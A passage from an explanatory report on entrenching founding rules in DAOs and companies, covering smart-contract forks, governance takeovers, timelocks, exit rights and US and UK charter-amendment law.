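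The code also locked the stolen ether in an offshoot of the fund for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to respond. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, proposed a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that splits off anyone who does not adopt it. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, more than 85% supported the plan, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. On 20 July most of the network adopted new software that moved the fund's ether, including the stolen part, into a contract that let investors claim refunds.

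The fork left The DAO's code unchanged but took away the ether it controlled. A minority refused to install the new software and continued the old blockchain under the name Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether. Anyone who had owned ether outside The DAO before the split now owned the same amount on both blockchains. The Free Church minority had needed a House of Lords ruling to recover its property, but these dissenters could keep both their rules and their coins without going to court. The coins did not keep their full value, though, because most users and businesses stayed with the majority.

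The fork fits Suber's acceptance model, because a contract's code is unchangeable only while the people running the blockchain accept the history that contains it. Salehi and colleagues found no other case in which Ethereum's users had overridden a contract in this way.

### The Parity freeze

The next large group to ask for a rescue was refused. Parity Technologies, a software company, wrote a multi-signature wallet that many projects used to store their funds. Each wallet was a short contract that saved space by taking most of its code from one shared contract. The shared contract had no owner because nobody had completed its setup. In November 2017 a user took ownership of it and then deleted it, apparently by accident.

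The 587 wallets that depended on the shared contract stopped working, which froze about 514,000 ether, then worth roughly $150 million. The contract's address was fixed in each wallet's code, so the owners could not point their wallets to a working copy. An upgradeable proxy would have let an administrator repair the problem in one transaction. Code that can never be replaced should not depend on code that somebody can delete, so the shared contract also needed better protection.

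In April 2018 a Parity employee proposed a change to Ethereum that would restore the missing code. It would have been technically simpler than the 2016 rescue, and nobody would have lost ether. But in an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, about 55% opposed it and 39% supported it. Parity said that it did not want to split the network, and Ethereum's developers never adopted the change.

The difference probably had more to do with politics than principle. The DAO had held about a seventh of all ether, while the frozen Parity wallets held around half a percent, which meant far fewer people had a direct interest in a rescue. In 2016 users also had a deadline to stop a thief, whereas the Parity ether was stuck. A second rescue might also have led everyone who lost money to a bug to expect one. An organization that relies on the wider community to correct its charter therefore needs to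 be large or widely supported.

### *Van Loon* and contracts that nobody owns

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that make payments harder to trace. Users put ether into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. At first, the developers could update the pools' code, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. They then announced a DAO, which could start new projects and change optional features but could not alter the pools. The pools kept working even after an attacker took over the DAO's votes in 2023.

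In August 2022 the US Treasury banned dealings with Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The ban covered 37 smart contracts, at least twenty of them immutable. Six users sued, lost in a district court and appealed. The statute lets the government block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest, so the appeal turned on whether the immutable contracts were anyone's property. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Don Willett held for a unanimous court that they were not, and that the Treasury had exceeded its authority.

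The court reasoned that nobody could own the pools because nobody could exclude anyone else from using them. NYU's *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* quotes the court's observation that the ban had not stopped even the North Korean hackers from retrieving their money. In April 2025 a Texas judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the sanctions, which it had already lifted, according to Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al*.

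The developers' decision to give up control had legal as well as technical consequences. Willett describes making a contract immutable as an irreversible step. That appears to be true of the pools, but not of every contract whose owner has renounced control, as the contracts with a faulty lock show. A court that applied the ruling to another contract would have to examine that contract's code.

The ruling may not help many DAOs. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many keep some control over their contracts, and that those contracts could still count as property. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* points out that the decision also left the government's power to prosecute the people involved largely untouched. US prosecutors had already charged two Tornado Cash developers with money laundering.

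### When mistakes are permanent too

The six friends who left a zero off their withdrawal limit can take out only 100 coins a month. If their contract holds 6,000 coins and nobody can change it, they will need five years to move the money to a corrected one. With an ordinary contract, they could have agreed to correct the mistake or asked a court to correct it. *Blockchain Mutability* (2019) reports that such remedies do not work properly on smart contracts, and that some researchers want new standards for altering and undoing these contracts.

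More serious errors let attackers take the money. Liu and colleagues reviewed 42 contracts that attackers had exploited in 27 incidents, causing total losses of more than $2 billion. Fifteen of the contracts were upgradeable proxies that a simple upgrade could repair. Their developers could stop the next attack without moving everyone to a new contract, although the power to upgrade had not prevented the earlier ones.

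Upgrades also cause losses. Wang and colleagues collected 37 incidents involving upgrades, with more than $400 million at stake. In 14 of them, someone had used an upgrade to insert malicious code, causing $115 million in losses. An honest repair can also go wrong. In April 2024 attackers took about $300,000 from Pike Finance, which moved funds between blockchains. Its developers fixed the flaw, but the new code arranged its stored data differently and could no longer find the record showing that the contract had already been set up. Another attacker used this to take control and stole $1.6 million.

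Neither set of figures shows which kind of contract is safer, because neither gives losses relative to the money each kind held. Wang and colleagues identify one advantage of fixed code, which is that attackers tend to find its flaws soon after deployment, whereas an upgrade can introduce a new flaw years later, when the contract holds far more money. This suggests keeping the power to upgrade while a contract is new and giving it up once its code has proved reliable.

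But a long record does not protect a contract against a new kind of attack. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would let attackers withdraw more from a Tornado Cash pool than they had put in. Because the pools hide who withdraws what, the theft might go unnoticed until a pool was empty. No administrator can install stronger cryptography in the pools, so without another hard fork, users could protect themselves only by withdrawing their money in time.

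Founders can limit this risk by making only part of a contract permanent. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* describes a design in which the core rules are permanent and administrators can change some settings, but existing agreements keep the settings they started with. The cooperative could make it a permanent rule that only the tenant who paid a deposit can withdraw it, and let the committee change the notice period for new tenants. Someone who took over the committee could still impose bad terms on new tenants, but not on current ones.

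## Votes, delays and exit rights in DAO upgrades

Someone has to decide when an upgradeable contract changes. Many DAOs give that power to a voting contract, so the proxy contract switches to new code only after token holders approve it. Suppose the housing cooperative runs its deposit contract this way and gives each of its 120 members one vote. An upgrade might go through these steps:

1. **Proposal.** A member with the backing of five others publishes the new code.
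2. **Voting delay.** Members have two days to read it before voting opens.
3. **Vote.** Members vote for five days.
4. **Quorum.** The contract checks that enough members voted and that enough of them were in favour.
5. **Timelock.** The approved upgrade waits for seven days.
6. **Veto.** During the wait, a small committee can cancel it.
7. **Execution.** The proxy switches to the new code.

Real DAOs vary or skip almost all of these steps. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compares 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Half vote on the blockchain, while the rest vote on a website called Snapshot and rely on trusted people to carry out the result. Spending proposals usually follow the same steps as upgrades, so weaknesses in those steps put both the rules and the money at risk.

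### Who may propose, and how soon voting starts

A proposal threshold stops people with little at stake from putting the founders' rules to a vote. In 19 of the 48 DAOs, only holders with a minimum number of votes can propose a change, and most of these DAOs require them to keep those votes until the change takes effect. In another 13, only certain trusted members can propose changes. This protects the founding rules more strongly, but it also lets a small group block an amendment that most members want.

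The voting delay gives opponents time to organize. Pahari and colleagues found delays of one to seven days in 11 DAOs and no delay in eight others. Without a delay, someone can buy votes and start a ballot at almost the same moment. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) cites a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In 10 of them, the attackers bought their votes on the open market.

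Many voting contracts count only the tokens people held when voting opened. This stops attackers from gaining votes by buying tokens during the ballot, but it also stops defenders. When someone spent about $1,800 on votes in March 2026 to try to take over the lending service Moonwell, Moonwell's supporters could not buy tokens to vote down the takeover proposal, according to MEXC. They had to find people who already held enough.

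### Quorums and the price of votes

A quorum is meant to stop a handful of people from changing the rules while everyone else is absent, but it does this badly if one person has enough votes to meet it. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined delegates, who vote on token holders' behalf. In the typical DAO, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest about 98%. In roughly two thirds of the DAOs with a measurable quorum, the largest delegate could meet it alone. Madhwal and colleagues point out that this calculation does not prove that anyone has taken control.

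The lending service Compound shows what a large holder can do within the rules. In 2024 a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound's DAO to move tokens from the treasury into a fund the group ran. The first proposal was cancelled, and 88% of votes went against the second. The third, Proposal 289, passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. It approved the transfer of 499,000 COMP, Compound's token, worth about $24 million. The Defiant's *Compound Governance Attack Reveals Inherent Vulnerabilities Of DAOs* reports that the proposer's wallet alone controlled over 81% of the 400,000 votes needed for a quorum. Dotcom's *Common Vulnerabilities* reports that only 57 of the roughly 290,000 addresses holding the token voted.

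Compound had no rule requiring a larger majority for a payment to the people proposing it. At the same turnout, a two-thirds rule would have required about 877,000 votes in favour, far more than the group had. Compound's team threatened to use a multi-signature wallet to remove the proposer's voting power, or to issue a new token that excluded everyone who had voted yes. The group then agreed to cancel Proposal 289 in exchange for a plan to share 30% of Compound's reserves with people who lock up their tokens. Many members called the proposal an attack, but its supporters could say, like the Free Church unionists, that they had won the vote by following the procedure.

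A quorum can also become meaningless when the organization itself funds the votes. In the Abracadabra shutdown, the treasury cast most of the votes, and Harrison traced most of the money behind the only other voter's tokens to the treasury as well. Compound began lending treasury tokens to delegates in August 2024 to increase participation. DL News reports that large holders later rejected a proposal to take the tokens back, despite its author's argument that voting power should come from risking one's own money.

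### The takeovers of 2026

Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven hostile takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. Blockaid sells a product that blocks such transactions, so it benefits if the threat looks serious, but some of the affected projects confirmed the attacks themselves. BonkDAO, which holds the treasury of a popular joke currency, said it was "the target of a malicious governance proposal", according to The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026).

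The table covers three of those takeovers and two later ones:

| Project | Date | Cost of the votes | Amount taken | Main missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token of Power | 9 June | Unknown; just over half of 16,384 tokens | $1.59 million | A delay after the vote |
| BonkDAO | 6 July | About $4.4 million | About $20 million | A delay after the vote |
| BarnBridge | 15 July | About $600 | About $777,000 | A majority that was expensive to buy |
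| Term Finance | 23 August | About $1,200 for the main vault | About $8.5 million | A timelock that a proposal could not switch off |
| Neutron | 22 September | About $20,200 | About $9.5 million, mostly trapped or recovered | A limit on votes acquired just before the deadline |

BonkDAO required votes equal to about 1% of all tokens, and the attacker could buy that many for less than a quarter of what the vote would release. Anyone could have compared those two amounts in advance. Raising the quorum makes such an attack more expensive, but it can stop honest proposals from passing when few people vote.

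Inactive projects are especially exposed because their votes become cheaper to buy as interest fades, but carry the same powers. BarnBridge had shut down in 2023, and Neutron, a blockchain with its own financial applications, had been in maintenance mode since June. Most of BarnBridge's losses fell on about 50 wallets whose owners had given its contracts permission to move their money years earlier and had never revoked that permission.

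According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage* (2026), the Neutron attacker acquired voting power 12 minutes before a fast-track ballot closed, which left opponents almost no time to respond. To protect against this, some DAOs, including Angle, Origin and Frax, extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, while Lido spends the last day of voting accepting only votes against a proposal. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) describes another last-minute vote in October, after which about $1 million in collateral moved.

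Neutron's vote gave the attacker control of two applications. Neutron's operators then paused the blockchain, and the operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, halted theirs for more than 24 hours. Toon's *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* (2026) quotes Cosmos Hub's statement that "the Hub itself was not exploited". The attacker got away with about $1.8 million. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* adds that the operators moved tokens from the attacker's wallet to one they controlled jointly. As after the theft from The DAO, the people running a blockchain stopped something its code allowed.

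### Code that differs from its description

Most voters read a proposal's summary rather than its code. On 20 May 2023, Tornado Cash's DAO approved an upgrade that its author described as the same as an earlier one. The code that took effect gave the author 1.2 million votes, while everyone else held about 700,000. The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports that the attacker took 483,000 governance tokens and sold 379,000 of them for about $680,000. The DAO had no check that the code taking effect was the code voters had reviewed.

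The attacker could not take the money in Tornado Cash's immutable main pools, but one pool on another blockchain was upgradeable and so at risk. The attacker later proposed giving back control of the votes. Members could do little but hope that this proposal's description was accurate.

Similarly, a BonkDAO proposal promised a reward to people who voted yes, but a hidden clause transferred 4.43 trillion tokens to the attacker, Halborn reports. *Be Careful What You Vote For* (2023), on DSHR's Blog, compares such votes to ballot propositions in California, where a neutral official writes the summary, while in these DAOs the proposer wrote it.

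### Timelocks and the power to remove them

A timelock delays an approved change so that people can discover what they have approved, cancel it or take their money out. Beanstalk, which issued a dollar-pegged currency, made emergency proposals wait 24 hours before they could pass with about two thirds of the votes, but had no delay after the vote. On 17 April 2022, someone borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which the borrower repays within the same transaction, and briefly held about 80% of the votes. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that the vote, the approval and the transfer of $182 million all happened in that transaction.

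The attacker kept about $77 million after repaying the loan, and Beanstalk's currency fell from about a dollar to 11 cents. Members had warned the founders about this risk months earlier. Even a two-thirds supermajority protects a rule only if opponents cannot borrow the votes for a few seconds. A delay between the vote and its execution would have made a flash loan useless here, because the lender requires immediate repayment. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, notes that many projects get the same protection from a delay between the proposal and the start of voting.

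Term Finance had a timelock, but voters could remove it. In its vaults, which lend out depositors' money, a proposal passed unless depositors objected. In August 2026 an outsider published a proposal that stayed visible for six days. Nobody objected, and it took effect 12 seconds after voting closed. The vault's seven-day timelock should have delayed it, but the proposal first set the delay to zero.

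This was a two-step repeal carried out in one transaction. The timelock protected the vault but did not cover changes to its own delay. Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, suggests either making any change to the delay wait out the existing delay, or fixing the delay so that voters cannot change it. The first option works like the extra words in the cooperative's clause 9.

Term Labs, which develops the service, confirmed "a governance exploit impacting Term vaults". When The Block published *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), Term Labs had not explained how an outsider gained the right to propose the change or why the safeguards failed. The loss was about 68% of the vaults' assets. BlockSec (2026) writes that the attacker dominated the vote, which was possible with the 0.017% of the main vault's shares that Sawinyh found the attacker held, because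 nobody else voted. The Defiant's *Term Finance Permanently Shuts Meta Vaults After Exploit* reports that Term closed those vaults for good but let depositors withdraw what remained.

A delay also helps only if someone is watching for harmful proposals. In the same month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance noticed a suspicious proposal that threatened another DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million. Binance helped to stop it with fewer than 48 hours left before it would take effect (Faridi, 2026, *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*). Term's depositors had six days to spot the proposal that threatened them, but apparently none of them looked.

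### Acting before the vote, or ignoring it

None of these steps matters if the people holding the money spend it without waiting for the result. In spring 2023, the Arbitrum DAO's first proposal asked members to approve several governance rules and a budget of 750 million tokens, worth about $1 billion. With a day of voting left, 75% of votes were against it. By then members had discovered that the foundation behind the project was already spending the tokens and had converted some of them into dollar-pegged currency. The DAO had no safeguard that kept the tokens locked until members voted to release them.

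In 2022, token holders of Aragon, which makes software for DAOs, voted to put a treasury of about $174 million under the DAO's control. In May 2023 the association that held the money refused to hand it over, citing a "coordinated social engineering and 51% attack". The association may have been right about the danger, since a hostile majority could have emptied the treasury, but its refusal showed that the token holders' votes were only advisory.

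### How long a delay dissenters need

A timelock lets dissenters leave only if it gives them enough time to notice the decision, make up their minds and withdraw their money. Suppose the cooperative approves an upgrade that lets the treasurer borrow tenants' deposits. One tenant waits for the result, takes three days to notice it and decide, and then has to give five days' notice to withdraw her deposit. She can leave before the upgrade takes effect only if the timelock lasts more than eight days.

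The cooperative publishes the proposal on day 0, opens voting on day 2 and closes it on day 7. The tenant gives notice on day 10 and receives her money on day 15. Whether she gets out in time depends on the timelock:

| Timelock | Upgrade takes effect | Tenant's deposit on that day |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 7 | Still in the contract |
| 2 days | Day 9 | Still in the contract |
| 7 days | Day 14 | Still in the contract, one day short |
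| 10 days | Day 17 | Withdrawn two days earlier |

She could have left sooner by starting when the change was proposed instead of waiting for the result of the vote. If she had started on day 0, she would have had her money by day 8, in time even with a two-day timelock. But she would then have to leave every time someone made a bad proposal, including those the members went on to reject.

Ten days may still be too short if many people leave at once, so a fixed delay is least reliable for very unpopular changes. Suppose forty tenants give notice on day 10 and the contract can pay only ten a day. The last ten receive their money on day 18, a day after the upgrade takes effect.

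### Leaving with a share of the treasury

Depositors can usually withdraw their own money, but members who leave a DAO normally lose their interest in its common treasury. Moloch DAO, which began funding work on Ethereum in 2019, gave its members the right to leave with a proportional share of the treasury. Its founders called this "ragequitting". This right resembles the appraisal rights that let some shareholders demand cash for their shares when they oppose a merger.

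In Moloch's original design, members had seven days to vote on a proposal, followed by a seven-day grace period before it took effect. Members who had voted no or had not voted could leave during the grace period. Those who had voted yes had to stay until the proposal took effect, so they could not approve an expense and leave the others to pay for it. If members who left gave up more than two thirds of the shares in the meantime, the proposal failed.

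The right to leave with a proportional share of the treasury can remove the incentive for a majority to seize it. Suppose a DAO has 100 shares and a treasury of 1,000 ether, and someone with 51 shares votes to take everything. The other members can leave with 490 ether, so the attacker gets only the 510 that the 51 shares were already worth. This protection works only if the dissenters notice the vote in time to leave and the treasury holds assets that the contract can divide.

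Nouns, a DAO that auctions one digital artwork a day and gives owners one vote per artwork, adopted a collective exit right in 2023. Owners of at least 20% of the artworks could together split off into a new DAO with their share of the treasury. Owners of more than half did so that September, taking about $27 million. The new DAO let its members withdraw their shares in cash, and most of them did.

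Some of those who left had disagreed with how Nouns spent its money. Others were traders who had bought artworks for less than the share of the treasury that came with them. An exit right can encourage this kind of trading when tokens cost less than the assets behind them, but traders can seek the same profit without one. Dotcom describes traders pushing for the closure of Digix, a DAO for a gold-backed currency, when its treasury held about $69 million and its tokens were worth about $29 million. Digix chose to wind down in 2020.

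Exit rights protect the members' money better than the founders' purpose. Suppose the cooperative requires nine tenths of its members to delete the affordable-rent clause, and 100 of the 120 want to delete it. They are eight votes short. If ten of the 20 who want to keep it leave with their share, 110 members remain and deleting the clause takes only 99 votes. The departing members have been treated fairly, but the 100 can now delete the clause.

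For the same reason, a right to leave with a share suits an investment club better than a charity. Donors to the Free Church gave their money for a purpose, and neither side in the dispute could claim a personal share of it. Letting members withdraw such money would defeat the founders' aim, even if everyone who stayed remained loyal.

### Objections that lengthen the delay

Lido pools people's ether and uses it to help run Ethereum in return for a reward. Depositors receive a token, stETH, that represents their ether. But holders of a different token vote on Lido's fees, operators and software upgrades (*Blockchain Governance*, 2024). Other people could therefore change the rules for depositors' money. Depositors also can't always withdraw quickly, because Ethereum limits how much ether can leave its staking system at once.

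In mid-2025 Lido introduced dual governance, which lets depositors slow down the voters. Depositors object by locking their stETH in a special contract. Once they have locked more than 1% of the ether in Lido, approved changes have to wait at least five days. The delay then rises steadily to 45 days at 10%:

Delay in days = 5 + 40 × (percentage locked − 1) / 9

If depositors lock 5.5%, for example, the delay is 5 + 40 × 4.5 / 9 = 25 days. They can unlock their tokens if the voters back down. If at least 10% remains locked after the 45 days, Lido blocks governance changes until the objectors have had a chance to withdraw their ether.

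The wait therefore grows with the number of people who want to leave, which deals with the cooperative's problem on day 18. It also gives depositors, who have money at risk but no vote, a way to resist changes, though they cannot propose or impose their own. However, anyone with enough stETH can delay a harmless upgrade, and small depositors depend on larger ones to reach 1%. Lido also has a committee that can break certain deadlocks.

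### Repairs that have to wait

Delays hold up good changes as well as bad ones. In 2021 Compound's voters approved an upgrade with a mistake in its reward formula, which let some users claim tokens they had not earned. The correction had to go through a vote of several days and then wait about another week. Dotcom reports that users wrongly claimed about $70 million in public view, and that about $147 million left the contract in total.

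Compound did have a group of four to six members who could act without a vote, but an emergency power helps only in the kinds of emergency its designers foresaw. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) lists only borrowing, transfers and a few other functions that the group could pause, and reward claims are not among them.

In 2026, a faulty price feed at Moonwell valued a token worth roughly $2,200 at about $1.12. Contributors noticed within four minutes and lowered the limits on the token's use, but repairing the feed took a five-day vote and a timelock, according to The Defiant. The error left Moonwell with $1.78 million in bad debt. Much of the damage may have happened in the first few minutes, so this figure does not measure the cost of the delay.

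A public vote on a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers before anyone can fix it. *Be Careful What You Vote For* argues that a DAO must either reveal the reason for an urgent repair or let a few trusted developers hide it from the voters. Term had a related problem after its loss. Closing a vault counted as a change of settings, so the proposal had to go through a waiting period for objections first.

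Dotcom suggests giving different actions different speeds, such as an immediate pause and an upgrade that takes a week. This suits founders fairly well, since a pause can stop damage without rewriting any rules. But a pause can also trap people who want to leave, unless withdrawals stay open.

### New holders of power

Whoever holds the emergency power may be no more trustworthy than the voters. Pahari and colleagues list 24 DAOs as voting through Snapshot, and in all of them a designated authority can veto a proposal. They conclude that vetoes make DAOs safer but undermine the promise of decentralized control. Even if a veto can only cancel changes, its holder can use it to protect their own position as well as to defend a founding constraint against a hostile majority.

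Powers that go beyond cancelling are riskier. Drift, a trading service, had a Security Council with administrative control over its contracts. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that on 1 April 2026 an attacker seized those powers in what Drift called a "rapid takeover" and stole about $280 million. The attacker did not need to win a vote, and took roughly seven times the combined amount taken in the five takeovers in the table.

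Other councils have used such powers to help victims. Arbitrum's Security Council intervened in the recovery effort after attackers exploited Kelp, another financial application. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* calls this intervention "surprising". Indexed Finance's DAO gave control of its timelock to a wallet run by former contributors after people tried to take the timelock over. In both cases, the organization relied on a few people's judgement instead of its ordinary rules.

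Key holders can also disappear. Swerve Finance gave control to a group of well-known industry figures, but nobody could find enough of them when decisions needed their signatures. The project stalled until its token holders took over. Someone then noticed that buying the votes would cost less than the money those votes controlled.

Moonwell's voters tried to make their emergency power temporary. In October 2022 they voted on a "Break Glass Guardian", a shared wallet that could take control away from the voting system. Goverland (2022) records that members would be free to remove it after 11 April 2023. But the guardian would end only if members voted to remove it, and they still had not done so when the hostile proposal of March 2026 appeared. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* named it as one of two ways to stop the attack. Two of the guardian's three key holders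 could bypass the timelock, which made it useful against the attack but a risk the rest of the time.

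## How company law lets charters be amended

A company's founders get most of their amendment rule from the government that registers the company, which can later change the rule, whereas a DAO's founders write their own. Two centuries ago, the trustees of an American college could hold their state to the exact terms of the college's charter, and a single shareholder could often hold a company to its charter in the same way. Today, the holders of a majority of the shares can usually change almost anything in a charter, including the company's purpose.

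### A charter the state could not rewrite

In 1769 King George III granted a charter to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. It named twelve trustees and let them choose their own successors, a power that *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) calls "the right of self-perpetuation". In 1816 the state legislature renamed the college a university, raised the number of trustees to 21 and let the governor and council appoint the new ones. It also created a board of 25 overseers with a veto over the trustees' main decisions. The old trustees sued to recover the college's charter, seal and account books.

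Dartmouth College's trustees won in the US Supreme Court in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, and the court held that the college's charter was a contract. Chan Robles' *Corporate Charters* explains that Chief Justice John Marshall saw it as an agreement between the college's donors and the Crown. The trustees had since taken the donors' place and New Hampshire the Crown's, so the state could not alter the terms without the trustees' consent.

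The decision settled who controlled the college, but not how closely the trustees had to follow its original purpose. Dartmouth grew out of a school for Native American children that donors in England had given money to support. Justice Joseph Story, who agreed with Marshall in a separate opinion, wrote that the charter left it to the trustees alone to decide how to apply the charity and who would benefit.

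Story also told the states how to avoid the ruling. If a legislature wanted the power to change a charter, he wrote, "it must be reserved in the grant". According to Open Textbooks, the states quickly began writing this power into new charters. Later they reserved it by general law for every charter granted afterwards. Some put it in their constitutions, which stopped a legislature from waiving it for a favoured company. Judges sometimes remarked that a state must use the power reasonably, but Chan Robles finds no sign that the US Supreme Court ever struck down a law for breaking that limit.

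Even a company whose charter reserved no such power had limited protection. In 1878 the court let Massachusetts apply its ban on alcohol to a company whose charter specifically authorized it to make beer.

### From unanimous consent to majority vote

For much of the nineteenth century, a fundamental change to a company also needed the consent of every shareholder. Suppose a canal company with 1,000 shares wants to build a railway instead, and one woman owns five shares, worth $250 in total. If she bought them because she believes in canals, she can refuse her consent and hold the company to its founding purpose. But she can also block the change until someone pays her $5,000 for her shares.

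*Squeeze-Out Mergers* describes how unscrupulous shareholders used this "nuisance value" to extract concessions. Most American states responded by letting a majority approve charter amendments, mergers and sales of a company's main assets. In return, many gave dissenters appraisal rights, which let them make the company buy their shares at a fair price. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Minority Buy-Outs* also traces these rights to a trade-off for giving up unanimity.

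A state law described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Voeller v. Neilston Warehouse Co* (1941) shows how strong such a right could be. When a company decided to sell substantially all its assets, a dissenting shareholder could name a price for their shares. The company then had six months to make a counter-offer, ask for an appraisal or abandon the sale. If it did none of these, the shareholder's figure became the fair price.

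The woman with five shares in the canal company can now leave with $250 but can no longer stop the railway. Appraisal can still discourage a change that many shareholders oppose. If the owners of 400 shares dissented, the company would have to find $20,000 in cash to pay them, and it might drop the plan. But like the exit rights in Moloch DAO, appraisal protects the dissenters' money, and the company's original purpose survives only if paying them costs too much.

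Majority rule also exposed minority shareholders to a new danger. *Fundamental Corporate Changes, Minority Shareholders, and Business Purposes*, an article published online in 2018, points out that a majority with the power to restructure a company can use that power to force out the minority on terms that favor the majority.

### Accrued dividends in *Keller* and *Havender*

Delaware's courts at first protected rights that shareholders had already earned. Preferred shares usually carry a fixed dividend, and if the company skips one, it often has to make up the payment before paying ordinary shareholders anything. If a preferred share earns $6 a year and the company skips five years of dividends, the holder is owed $30. In *Keller v. Wilson & Co.* (1936), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a company could not cancel accrued dividends by amending its charter.

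Four years later, in *Federal United Corp. v. Havender*, the same court let a company cancel accrued dividends through a merger. The preferred shareholders stood to lose the same thing in both cases, but the court reasoned that amendment and merger were separate procedures with separate rules.

The Delaware judge Fioravanti (2024), in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, uses the two cases to illustrate the doctrine of "independent legal significance". Under it, an action that follows one section of the company statute is valid even if the company could not have achieved the same result under another. *Havender* was controversial, and some people unsuccessfully recommended overruling it by statute. Delaware had some reason to treat the procedures differently, since it gave dissenters appraisal rights in a merger but not in an ordinary amendment. But for a preferred shareholder who had relied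 on *Keller*, appraisal rights would have been a poor substitute for the dividends.

Delaware has since given up the distinction in *Keller* as well. Its statute now lets a company cancel accrued dividends by amending its charter.

### Amendment under section 242

Suppose the housing cooperative is a Delaware corporation with 120 shares, one for each member, and its charter contains no special voting rules. Section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, sets out how it would amend its charter:

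1. The board of directors passes a resolution that contains the amendment and declares it advisable.
2. The board puts the amendment to a special meeting or the next annual meeting, and notifies the shareholders.
3. The shareholders vote. The amendment needs a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, which is 61 of 120, even if only 70 members take part.
4. If the amendment would harm the rights of a particular class of shares, a majority of that class must also approve it.
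5. The company files a certificate with the state, and the amendment takes effect.

Shareholders cannot start a charter amendment themselves. Open Casebook's *Introduction to the Law of Corporations* stresses that nobody can amend a charter against the board's will. Directors loyal to the founders can therefore block an amendment that every shareholder wants, though shareholders who feel strongly enough can usually elect a different board.

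Under the statute, a company may amend its charter to include anything it could lawfully have included at the start. The listed examples include changing its "powers and purposes", so the founders' purpose has no special status. The board can also delete the names of the first directors without shareholder approval.

The class vote gives founders one way to protect a purpose. If ten of the cooperative's 120 shares formed a separate class with a veto over rent increases, an amendment removing the veto would need six of those ten votes as well as 61 votes overall. But the protection covers only rights that belong to the shares themselves. Fox, the media company, has a class of shares that normally carries no votes. When Fox amended its charter to shield officers from some claims for damages, the Delaware courts held in 2024 that the change did not affect a special right of that class. By the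 same reasoning, a general commitment to affordable rents would probably not entitle anyone to a class vote.

Founders can instead write a supermajority requirement into the charter. Under Section 242, shareholders can change or repeal that requirement only by the same greater vote. Even if the charter doesn't say so, a simple majority therefore can't remove the requirement first and then amend the provisions it protected.

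### Entrenchment in British articles

A British company normally needs three quarters of the votes cast to amend its articles. In *Allen v Gold Reefs of West Africa* (1900), the judge Nathaniel Lindley held that shareholders must use this power in good faith for the benefit of the company as a whole. This test is fairly easy to pass. In *Allen*, the court upheld an amendment that in practice affected only the estate of one dead shareholder, who had owed the company money. Lindley also took a generous view of the power to change in his later dissent in the Free Church case.

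Section 22 of the Companies Act 2006 lets a company's articles set stricter conditions for changing particular provisions. For example, the cooperative's articles could require nine tenths of the votes, or a local charity's consent, to change the rent clause. The company must tell the public registrar about such conditions so that lenders and buyers can find them.

However, section 22 does not let founders make a rule permanent. The members can still change an entrenched provision if they all agree, and so can a court with the power to alter the articles. Under earlier law, founders could make a rule unalterable by declaring it so in a separate document, the memorandum of association. Parliament chose instead to leave every company a way to change its rules, so that no company is stuck with a mistake all its members want to correct.

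Section 22 also does not automatically protect the entrenching clause itself, as Delaware law does, so a careful British drafter would list that clause among the provisions that need the higher vote.

### Mergers that replace the charter

A Delaware company can avoid having to amend a protected clause by merging into another company whose charter lacks it. The other company can be an empty one set up for the purpose. A merger normally needs only a majority of the shares, so 61 members of the cooperative could approve one even if amending the rent clause required 80 votes.

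Whether a supermajority clause also covers mergers depends on a few words, as Fioravanti's account of the earlier cases shows:

| Case | Wording of the charter | Did it cover the merger? |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner* (1989) | "amend, alter or repeal" | No |
| *FLS* (1992) | "by amendment" of the charter "or otherwise" | No |
| *Avatex* (1998) | "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise" | Yes |
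| *Starkman* (1999) | "any amendments to or deletion of" | No |

In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex*, the company planned a merger in which it would disappear and its preferred shares would become ordinary ones. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the preferred shareholders were entitled to a vote because the company's charter mentioned mergers, and the merger would make that charter a "legal nullity", which amounted to repealing it. The court also told future drafters which words to use.

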